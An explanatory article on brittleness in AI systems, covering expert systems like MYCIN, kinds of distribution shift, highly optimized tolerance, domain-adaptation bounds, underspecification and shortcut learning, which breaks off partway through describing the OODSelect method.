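# Brittleness in AI systems: distribution shift, the limits of imitation, and the claim that AI designs are fragile

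## What it means for an AI system to be brittle

An AI system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions change but the task stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bicycles from photographs and may do badly on paintings of them. People easily recognise the objects in either style. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes military target recognition that might excel in clear weather and fail in fog.

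Brittleness matters in practice because most tests use familiar conditions, so a brittle system can pass them and then fail in use. Some people also use the word to argue more broadly that AI systems behave well only under narrow conditions because of how they are made. Observed failures are only part of the evidence needed to show that a design is fragile in this way.

### The expert systems of the 1980s

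In the 1980s, it became common to complain that expert systems were "brittle". These were programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought they were often very impressive within their specialities, but he called them brittle because almost none of them had common sense (*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, 1984). He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind, and that they usually failed to recognise their own limitations.

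His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended. McCarthy attributed the failure to gaps in what the program could represent. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death and, strictly speaking, none for patients.

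Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe a brittle system's competence as a high plateau with a steep drop at its edge. In their invented example, a program that diagnoses skin diseases concludes that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. People also reach the limits of their knowledge, they add, but the human plateau is much broader and the drop gentler, because a person who runs out of specialized knowledge can fall back on layers of general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit, for example, can look for a loose connection or switch the circuit off and on.

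These programs were narrow by design. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attributed much of their success to this narrowness, and Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. But a program ran into trouble with problems "not foreseen by its builders", as Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC*. They planned to spend a decade on the Cyc project, entering everyday facts into one enormous knowledge base that a program could fall back on.

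Most of the field instead let programs learn from examples. This changed the range in which programs work well, but their performance still drops sharply outside it. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* describes as brittle both an expert system outside its speciality and a learned model outside the range of its training data.

### What training optimises and what a test measures

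A learned system is a mathematical function *f* with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. Engineers collect *n* examples, each pairing an input *x* (a photograph, say) with a right answer *y* ("chair"). They also choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the function's answer gets worse. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on the examples as small as possible:

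(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The engineers want a small expected loss over all the cases the system might encounter, *R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]. They cannot compute it because nobody has all the cases, so they use the average loss over the sample instead. Liu and colleagues state that this substitution requires each example to be an independent draw from the same probability distribution. A distribution here is a complete account of how often each combination of input and answer occurs, and the one that supplies the examples is the training distribution.

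Test scores depend on the same condition. Because training fits the function to its examples, its score on those examples overstates how well it does on new ones, so engineers hold some examples back for testing. If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 held-back photographs right, the standard error of that figure is 0.3 percentage points. The figure is an accurate measure of performance on the training distribution. Testing on a million more photographs would make it more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how well the classifier does on paintings.

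The averaging also hides poor accuracy on rare inputs. Suppose that one in a hundred training images of road signs shows snow, and that a classifier is right on 99% of the clear images but only 40% of the snowy ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.4%. In a place where half the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 69.5%, even though the classifier and the meanings of the signs are unchanged.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

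A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the conditions of use. Three quantities are enough to distinguish the main kinds. P(x) is how often each input *x* occurs, P(y) is how often each answer *y* is correct, and P(y|x) is the probability that *y* is correct given *x*.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) differs between training and use, while P(y|x) stays fixed. The road signs and the paintings are both examples. A function that was right about every possible input would lose no accuracy under such a shift, so any loss shows that the function was already wrong on some inputs that were rare or absent in training. One standard remedy is to reweight the training examples, multiplying each one's loss by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. For the road signs, the loss on each snowy image would be multiplied by 50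 and the loss on each clear one by about 0.5. This works only if the training set contains some snowy images, and it can't correct for the shift to paintings if the training set contains none.

Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, P(y), while the inputs typical of each class, P(x|y), stay the same. An epidemic is the usual example. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) explains that the disease causes the symptoms, so it can become more common without presenting any differently. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of people without it do. When 1% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has about a 7% probability of having it. When 20% have it, the probability is 67%. A program trained in months when influenza is rare will therefore miss many cases in the winter. Label shift is the easiest of the three shifts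 to correct, because anyone who knows the new frequencies can adjust the predictions using Bayes' theorem, without retraining, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct outputs, even though the inputs may look the same as before. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a lender using a model when the economy suddenly changes. An applicant with the same income, debts and employment record as a good borrower from last year is now likely to default. The model can't be corrected from the inputs alone, because nobody knows how the relation between *x* and *y* has changed until new outcomes come in.

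Covariate shift is the central case of brittleness, because the correct answer to each input stays the same and the system still fails to give it. Concept shift is a marginal case. When the correct answers change, the task has changed, and a model that keeps giving last year's answers is out of date. A human loan officer who hadn't heard about the recession would make the same mistakes.

Terminology varies between authors. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift", Liu and colleagues classify covariate shift under "individual selection bias", and some older work uses "concept shift" for distribution shift in general. Real cases also don't always fit neatly into one category. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the standard definitions fix some of the distributions and often leave open what happens to the rest. If a hospital buys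 a new scanner and moves to a poorer district, several of these distributions will probably change together.

### Inaccuracy, malfunction and attack

Brittleness is a large drop in performance when conditions change, so detecting it takes at least two measurements. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on photographs and 59% on paintings is poor but not brittle. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compared 12 recent language models on ordinary accuracy and on brittleness when the context of a question changes, and found that the more accurate models were not reliably less brittle. A model's brittleness could also vary with the type of question. The average brittleness rate was 32.4% on a set of safety questions and 15.1% on common-sense questions, and the gap between the two ranged from under one percentage point in one model to nearly 56 in another.

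Robustness, the usual opposite of brittleness, has a looser and a stricter meaning. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, cites an international standard under which a robust system maintains its performance under any circumstances. It notes that the research literature mostly uses a narrower definition, under which a model is robust on a given input if a specified set of disturbances to that input leaves its output unchanged. This second definition doesn't require the output to be correct, so a classifier that answered "chair" to everything would be robust on every input.

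Brittleness differs from random malfunction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) classes brittleness as a fault of models, and timeouts and nondeterminism (different outputs from identical inputs) as faults of tools and interfaces. Repeated tests can tell them apart. A timeout affects clear and foggy images alike and usually goes away on a second try, whereas a brittle classifier keeps failing on the foggy ones. Many language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the sign of brittleness in them is a higher error rate under certain conditions, and a single wrong answer is weak evidence.

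Brittle failures are also harder to notice than breakdowns. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which covers the rules requiring firms to keep their services running, notes that an AI component can answer every request on time but incorrectly, while controls built to detect outages show full availability.

A brittle system can fail with or without an attacker. Fog and adversarial camouflage can defeat the same target-recognition system, but only the camouflage involves someone who searched for the weakness. The distinction matters for measurement, because a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary images is negligible in ordinary use but may be the only one that matters to an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), among others, uses "brittleness" only for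 sensitivity to such very small changes. The wider usage, which also covers fog and paintings, is closer to what McCarthy meant.

### When a failure belongs to the design

A bug is a departure from what the makers intended, such as a mistyped dose or a mislabeled photograph, and correcting it makes the system work as planned. A design failure follows from how the makers built the system and would recur if they built it the same way again. MYCIN's cholera advice was a design failure. Every rule involved could have been medically sound, and another team with the same plan would also have produced a program with no representation of death. Adding a rule for cholera would have fixed that case, but the program would have been no better at handling other cases in which the patient's survival depended on something other than killing bacteria.

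The design of a learned system includes its training data, loss and training procedure. Training normally starts from random parameters, so engineers can rebuild the system by training it again on the same data from a different starting point. Individual errors will differ between runs. If a weakness on paintings appears in run after run, and no run had any paintings to learn from, the weakness belongs to the design. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* describes a car's autopilot that encountered a stationary emergency vehicle on a highway, a situation that would not have come up in training.

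The phrase "the same way" matters here. If the engineers add paintings, or a thousand stationary fire engines, they have changed the design, and the failure may disappear. A failure can therefore be a true property of one design and be absent from the next. Even when a system fails because of how its makers built it, we need a further argument to conclude that systems of its general kind will always fail that way.

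### Imitation and learning from outcomes

How a system learns affects the conditions under which it fails, and two methods matter most. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record the situations an expert such as a human driver encounters and the action the expert takes in each, then train a function to predict the action from the situation. This is the training procedure described above, with the expert's action as the right answer, so it makes the same-distribution assumption too. That assumption is harder to satisfy here than in image classification, where the system's answer has no effect on the next photograph. A driver's steering changes what the road looks like a second later, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes.

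Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to imitate human text. In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a passage, most of it written by people, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token the writer used. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Repeated over an enormous body of text, this training amounts to behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers then train the model further, partly on demonstrations of good answers.

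Reinforcement learning, or learning from outcomes, needs no demonstrator. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a programming task, the score might be whether the code passes a set of tests. Training aims to maximise the expected score, using examples from the system's own behaviour, including the awkward situations its mistakes produce. A system that learns this way can find solutions no expert showed it. However, it is still maximising an average over the tasks its developers chose, under the scoring rule they wrote, and both can differ from what it meets in use.

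## Why training settles behaviour only for expected conditions

Because training minimises an average loss, a system with limited resources may handle rare cases badly in exchange for handling common ones well. When brittleness comes from this trade-off, making the system more robust worsens its performance in ordinary conditions. Brittleness can also come from underdetermination. Cases that never occur in the training examples do not affect the loss, and many different functions can fit the examples equally well while giving different answers elsewhere. A more robust system may then have been available that performed just as well in ordinary conditions.

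### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes the trade-off in engineered and evolved systems generally. The title is their term for systems that cope very well with the disturbances their design took into account, but are unusually sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

Their main example is a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark. Dense planting leaves more trees to harvest but also joins them into larger patches. If a forester plants at random, the yield stops rising at a critical density, where one connected patch begins to span the forest, and falls towards zero beyond it.

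A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle began with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. They reached yields above 0.9. The resulting forest consisted of compact patches separated by thin firebreaks. The patches were larger and the firebreaks fewer where sparks were rarer.

This layout depends on the forecast of where sparks will land. If the forester plans for sparks concentrated in one area but they land evenly over the grid, large fires become more frequent than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets the fire through to the next patch. A randomly planted forest does no worse when the sparks move, because its layout never depended on where they land, but its fires are larger on average to begin with.

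Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic picture of any particular system, but they see the same pattern in power grids, organisms and computer networks. For example, a computer network that easily survives the loss of a router can be extremely sensitive to a bug in its software.

### A worked example

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a simpler model, in which a designer divides a fixed budget of protection among several kinds of event. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Events A, B and C have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The designer gives each event *i* an amount of protection *r*ᵢ, the three amounts add up to 1, and the loss when event *i* happens is 1/*r*ᵢ. The designer wants the smallest expected loss:

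*L* = Σ *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ

At the best division of protection, moving a little from one event to another does not lower the expected loss. Extra protection for event *i* lowers that loss at the rate *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ², so this rate must be the same for all three events. Therefore *r*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ.

| Event | Planned probability | Optimised protection | Loss, optimised design | Loss, equal protection | Changed probability |
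|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.703 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.222 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.074 | 13.5 | 3 | 0.80 |

With the planned probabilities, the optimised design has an expected loss of about 1.8, compared with 3 for equal protection. If the probabilities change to those in the last column, the optimised design's expected loss rises to about 11.4, almost all of it from event C, while the expected loss for equal protection stays at 3.

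The optimised design gives event C about 7% of the protection, although C's planned probability is only 1%. Even so, if the probabilities move steadily from the planned values to the changed ones, the optimised design loses its advantage over the other design about an eighth of the way through, when the probability of C has reached about 11%.

The example illustrates the logic and is not evidence about any AI system. In a learned system, the probabilities would correspond to how often different cases appear in the training data, and protection would correspond to a limited resource such as parameters.

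### When the trade-off need not bind

The conflict in the example depends on protection being scarce. Manning and colleagues subtract a constant from the loss so that an event with a full unit of protection adds nothing to it. A designer with three units could therefore protect fully against all three events with zero loss, whatever their probabilities. Similarly, a larger model may have enough spare capacity to learn the snowy road signs without getting worse at the clear ones.

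The conflict also depends on how narrowly the designer plans. Suppose the designer still has only one unit but optimises for an even mixture of the planned and changed probabilities. The expected loss is then about 2.6 under the planned probabilities and 2.8 under the changed ones, both lower than with equal protection. Broader training data can help a learned system in the same way. With a fixed budget, however, the broader design does worse than the narrow one when the forecast is right, since the narrow design then loses only 1.8.

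The loss in average performance from caution depends on the system, and it can be small. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) returned to the forest model and gave large fires extra weight, as a cautious forester would. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with more, while very large fires became much rarer. The sparks in these calculations still landed where the forester expected. It was only a conjecture that such a forest would also withstand a change in the sparks, and Newman and colleagues note that the loss could be larger in other models.

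The essay *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025) argues that developers push chatbots into a highly optimized state by repeatedly training them on human feedback. It offers an analogy but no measurements. A drop in a system's ordinary performance when engineers make it more robust would be evidence of a trade-off between the two. A later section covers Robin Hanson's related argument about ageing software.

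### A bound on error in new conditions

A model's error in familiar conditions puts some limit on its error in new ones, but only with further assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out such a limit for models that choose between two answers. Let *S* be the training distribution and *T* the distribution in use. For every model *h* in the family of models under consideration,

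ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

Here ε_T(*h*) is the model's error rate in use and ε_S(*h*) is its error rate on the training distribution, which engineers can estimate from examples held out of training.

The distance *d*(*S*, *T*) depends on the family of models as well as on the two distributions. Any two models in the family give different answers on some fraction of inputs from *S* and some fraction of inputs from *T*. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of models. Estimating it requires inputs from both settings but not the correct answers for them. Engineers can approximate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the estimated distance.

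The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, which is the smallest sum of error rates on *S* and *T* that any single model in the family achieves. If λ is large, no model in the family does well in both settings, and a low error on the training distribution is no reason to expect a low error in use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier is wrong on 5% of photographs, that half the distance between photographs and paintings is 0.10, and that the best joint model is wrong on 2% of each, so λ is 0.04. The classifier is then wrong on at most 19% of paintings (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04), and it may be wrong on far fewer.

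The proof compares *h* with the best joint model. On *T*, *h* can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint model or where the joint model is wrong. The rate at which the two models disagree is higher on *T* than on *S* by at most half the distance, and on *S* they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the distance gives the bound. When engineers estimate the distance from samples, the theorem adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow and is larger for more flexible model families.

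The bound gives no useful guarantee if the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones and the family is very flexible. Such a family contains two models that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. Half the distance is then 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%. A less flexible family may reduce the distance, but λ may then be large, and nobody can calculate λ without correct answers from the new conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a term like this, which cannot be estimated, as apparently unavoidable in such bounds.

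Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case in which the distance is tiny and the model still fails. In a whole-number version, the inputs run from 0 to 999. The training inputs are the odd numbers, for which the correct answer is always 0, and the inputs in use are the even numbers, for which it is always 1. Each model in the family answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there upwards. Because old and new inputs alternate, these models barely distinguish the two sets, and half the distance is only 0.002. Yet a model that always answers 0 is right on every training input and wrong on every new one. λ is 0.998, so the bound is exactly 1.

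This case counts as covariate shift, because no input changes its correct answer. The paper's theorems show that covariate shift does not guarantee success, even when combined with either a small distance or a small λ. This holds for every learning method that gets no correct answers from the new conditions. Reweighting the training examples, the standard remedy for covariate shift, can also make results worse. The paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

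No cleverer method could avoid the problem. Two versions of the new conditions could have the same inputs but opposite correct answers. If the training data are the same for both, a learner produces the same model in either case. Its two error rates then add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any learner that has examples only from the old conditions.

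These are worst-case results and do not mean that models usually fail on new inputs. When a model succeeds on inputs unlike any in its training data, something besides the data must have favoured the right answers, such as how engineers represented the inputs, the model family or the training procedure.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Chance can also affect which model results from training. D'Amour and Heller (2021) summarise a large study of this effect in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. They use "underspecification" to mean the gap between what engineers want from a model and what the training and testing procedure enforces.

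The team trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers with the same procedure and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The models performed almost identically on the usual test photographs, but their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests that corrupted the photographs with changes such as motion blur or pixelation. A model that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another, so an engineer could not simply test for blur and keep the best model.

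The researchers found a similar pattern in a larger model that had first trained on much more data, 300 million images, when they varied only the seed of its final training stage. In models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing the seed affected performance on images from a new type of camera more than ordinary tests would have suggested. For models that recognise skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy for particular skin types varied. The seed also affected how far the predictions of language models of the time relied on associations between gender and occupation.

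These results complicate the idea that retraining can reveal a design failure, because here the design left part of the behaviour undetermined, and that part depended on the random seed. Some of the fifty classifiers handled a given corruption better than others with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, a difference that is hard to explain as a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. But this variation does not show that any of them was robust. Where all the models lose accuracy, the cause may be something they share, such as the shortcut features discussed in the next section.

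The same reasoning is relevant to AI safety. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests cannot give enough assurance about a widely used AI system, because two networks can perform equally well in training and generalise differently. A later section considers what this implies about the goals of AI systems.

### Continuing a pattern beyond the training range

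The simplest kind of missing data lies beyond the training range. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, from *x* = −π to π, and then tested it on the next cycle. Its average error was 0.3% of the wave's average size within the training range, but 155.9% on the next cycle, where always answering zero would have given an error of 100%.

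An otherwise identical network, trained on sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x*, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Because the wave repeats, every point in the new cycle has the same sine and cosine as a point in the old one, so the network's inputs stayed within the range it was trained on. The comparison is uneven because one of the second network's inputs was the answer, but it still shows that two networks can have the same error inside the training range and errors that differ by a factor of about 520 outside it.

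A formula can also match the training data and be wrong outside the training range. One degree-nine polynomial stays within 1.1% of the sine wave over that range but diverges rapidly outside it. If the measurements are noisy, it may be impossible to tell whether the sine wave or the polynomial produced them.

Aguilar and colleagues calculate how far data inside the range can help with such a choice. Suppose two candidate processes differ there by a typical amount ε (the root-mean-square difference), and a researcher has *n* measurements with random noise of standard deviation σ. For any method of choosing, the chance of picking the true process, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

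Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is one hundredth of σ, this limit is 52% for 100 measurements, 69% for 10,000 and 98% for 160,000. If the candidates agree exactly inside the range, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many measurements there are.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this limit does not apply to the sine-wave experiment, which had no noise. The data could in principle have distinguished the wave from the polynomial, so the network's failure also reflects which functions its structure and training tended to produce.

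A few measurements from just outside the training range can make it much easier to choose between candidates. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues compared sines and cosines, two sets of polynomial terms and the raw number as ways of representing *x*. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests each candidate on it, picked the sines and cosines, the correct choice, in 81.3% of the trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Testing the candidates on a narrow strip beyond the training range picked the sines and cosines every time, because the wrong candidates begin to diverge there. If two candidates move apart at a rate of at least *r* per unit of distance, and ε is their typical difference inside the range, then their typical difference over a strip of width √3·ε/*r* is at least as large.

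This method works only if someone obtains data from outside the original range and the right candidate is on the list. Otherwise the choice depends on assumptions in the representation and the model. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict a planet's orbital period from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star. They trained the models on planets close to their stars and tested them on planets further out. A neural network using the raw numbers had an error of 6.9% on the close planets and 79.0% on the distant ones. Simple linear regression on the logarithms of the same numbers had errors of 4.2% and 3.8%. Kepler's third law is a straight-line relation between those logarithms, so the regression already had the right form. A neural network using the logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the distant planets, so a suitable representation is not enough if the model does not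 take advantage of it.

A similar test used microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals with different staining methods. Aguilar and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored about 0.998 for the hospitals in its training data and 0.754 for a new one. Converting all the images to a common set of stain colours, with a method based on the physics of the dyes, raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984 and cut the variation between random seeds by a factor of about 60. An arbitrary change of colours lowered the score to 0.631. A simple standardisation of each image worked as well as the physics-based method, scoring 0.987, so the classifier did not need an exact theory of staining.

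Pretraining on a large amount of other data can also give a model assumptions. TimesFM, which was pretrained on many time series, continued the raw sine wave with an error of 8.9%. When the data came from the polynomial, it still continued the wave, and its error was 99.8%.

A partly correct assumption can be worse than none. In a test with four interacting periodic inputs, treating only some as periodic gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 on new data, compared with 0.35 when none were treated that way. In another test, a representation with a 10% error in the frequency had a smaller error than the exact one inside the training range (0.004 against 0.008), but outside that range its error was about thirty times larger.

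## Shortcuts, and how much accuracy is lost when data change

With underspecification, the training data do not determine how a model will behave in new conditions. In other cases they do, but the model learns a function that fails in those conditions. The usual cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

### When the shortcut is the best answer

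Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and its training set contains equal numbers of each. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs. The animal's shape is harder to make out and agrees with the label in 90%. For either animal, the two features disagree with the label independently. Engineers then use the classifier in a region where the background agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

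| Background | Shape | Share of training photographs | Share in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 9% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 1% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 81% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 9% |

The choice of feature matters only when the two disagree, which happens in 14% of the training photographs. The background indicates the correct label in about two-thirds of those. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the background every time and scores 95%, while one that followed the shape would score 90%. In the new region, a classifier that follows the background scores 10%, far worse than guessing, while one that followed the shape would still score 90%.

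Training worked as it should. No classifier using these two features can do better on the training distribution, and more photographs from the same source would not change that. The classifier is still brittle, because the correct label for a cow is the same in the new region.

The best classifier would follow the shape instead if the background agreed with the label in fewer than 90% of the training photographs. The engineers could achieve this by replacing slightly more than a ninth of the photographs with ones in which the background agrees with the label only half the time.

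*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of one cause, shortcut learning. It points to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that it may be common to biological and artificial learners. Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists well-known cases in image classifiers, including one that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and one that recognised wolves by snow in the background. Later sections cover similar cases in driving and the video game CoinRun.

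### The preference for simple features

In the example, the model relies on the background because the background predicts the label better than the shape does. Neural networks can also favour a shortcut that has no such advantage. Engineers usually train them by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

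Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this tendency is. They built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but some were simpler than others. In one, each image joined a handwritten digit to a more complicated photograph. To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised some of them in the test examples. When they randomised the simplest feature, the networks did no better than guessing, scoring about 0.5 on the ranking measure used for the lymph-node images above, but when they randomised all the other features instead, the score stayed at a perfect 1.00. Networks of several architectures had all ignored everything except the simplest feature.

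A preference for simplicity is often useful. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often present it as a form of Occam's razor that helps networks do well on new data. Experiments that show the harm simplicity bias can do mostly use artificial datasets, because features in ordinary photographs are hard to define exactly. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the networks in practical use.

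Delzer and Bender's experiments offer some evidence from more realistic images. They built several training sets in which a shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time, then measured accuracy on the type of image where the network did worst. Accuracy on that type was 1.8% when the shortcut was the brightness of the background and 7.3% when it was the boldness of a watermark. It was 38.2% when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender, which is visually much more complicated. The comparison is rough because the three tasks also differ in other ways.

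The reason a network uses a shortcut affects how much accuracy it loses when engineers remove the shortcut. The cow classifier loses five percentage points of ordinary accuracy if engineers make it rely on shape, which is the kind of trade-off the previous section described. Shah and colleagues' networks could have used the other features with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

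If shortcuts like the one in the example were the main difference between models, models with better test scores would be less accurate when the data change. For example, suppose cow classifiers differ only in *t*, the fraction of cases in which they follow the background when the two features disagree. Their accuracy is 0.90 + 0.05*t* on the training distribution and 0.90 − 0.80*t* in the new region, so for each percentage point a classifier gains in the first setting, it loses 16 in the second.

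By contrast, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models that did better on their training distribution also did better on a shifted one in most of the cases they studied. They tested many models on everyday photographs, satellite images, wildlife photographs and an artificial task of judging an object's position. The relation held across model architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, and it was more precise than domain adaptation theory would suggest.

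Models fall close to a straight "line" when researchers plot one accuracy against the other on a stretched scale. They convert each accuracy with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 61%.

This finding is compatible with severe brittleness. A line can slope upwards even if every model on it loses 40 points after the shift, because the slope depends on which models do better than others, not on how much accuracy they all lose. The models may also still use shortcuts. A better network that recognised shapes correctly 97% of the time would do best to follow the shape, and it would score 97% in both regions. Models that differ mainly in how well they recognise shapes can therefore produce a rising line, whereas models that differ mainly in how much they rely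 on the background produce a falling one.

Miller and colleagues reported weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation can reverse when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. They add that shortcuts can create these conditions by overshadowing the more complex features that matter.

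### Diverse data and the robustness of CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an encouraging exception to the usual losses. It kept much more of its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image than earlier classifiers that were about as accurate on familiar ones. It differed from them in several ways at once, including the amount of training data, the use of captions in place of fixed labels, and the loss function, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption.

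*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined these differences and ruled out the size of the training set, the language and the loss function as explanations for the large gain. Robustness changed substantially when the researchers replaced images from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with images from YFCC, which come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They concluded that the choice of training distribution accounted for most of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped mainly by making it easier to assemble a large and varied training set.

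This fits the cow example, where a small share of photographs with unusual backgrounds is enough to change which feature works best. But a year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. It also noted that some earlier experiments used models with low accuracy, so their conclusions may not apply to the best models.

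Even if diverse data explain the gain, the model may have learned features that work in conditions it has never encountered, or its training set may contain more of the conditions that researchers use as tests. Both make the model more useful, but only the first would help in a new condition.

### Reversals hidden in the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages conceal harmful shortcuts. Researchers have often taken accuracy on the line as a sign that such shortcuts are rare in practice. In an invented example of how an average could hide one, model A scores 80% on its training distribution and model B scores 90%. On three-quarters of the images from a new setting, A scores 60% and B scores 80%. On the remaining quarter, A scores 50% and B only 30%. B still has the better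 average in the new setting, 67.5% against 57.5%, but is the worse choice for that last quarter of the images.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets without prior information about what the images have in common. For each dataset, they first train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the same training data. They record each model's accuracy on images held back from the training data and whether it classifies each image from the new setting correctly. They then choose a subset size *S* and look for the *S* images from the new setting on which accuracy has the lowest correlation, across models, with accuracy on the held-back images.

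There are far too many subsets to try them all. Instead, each image *j* gets a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(*s*)) + λ(*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)²

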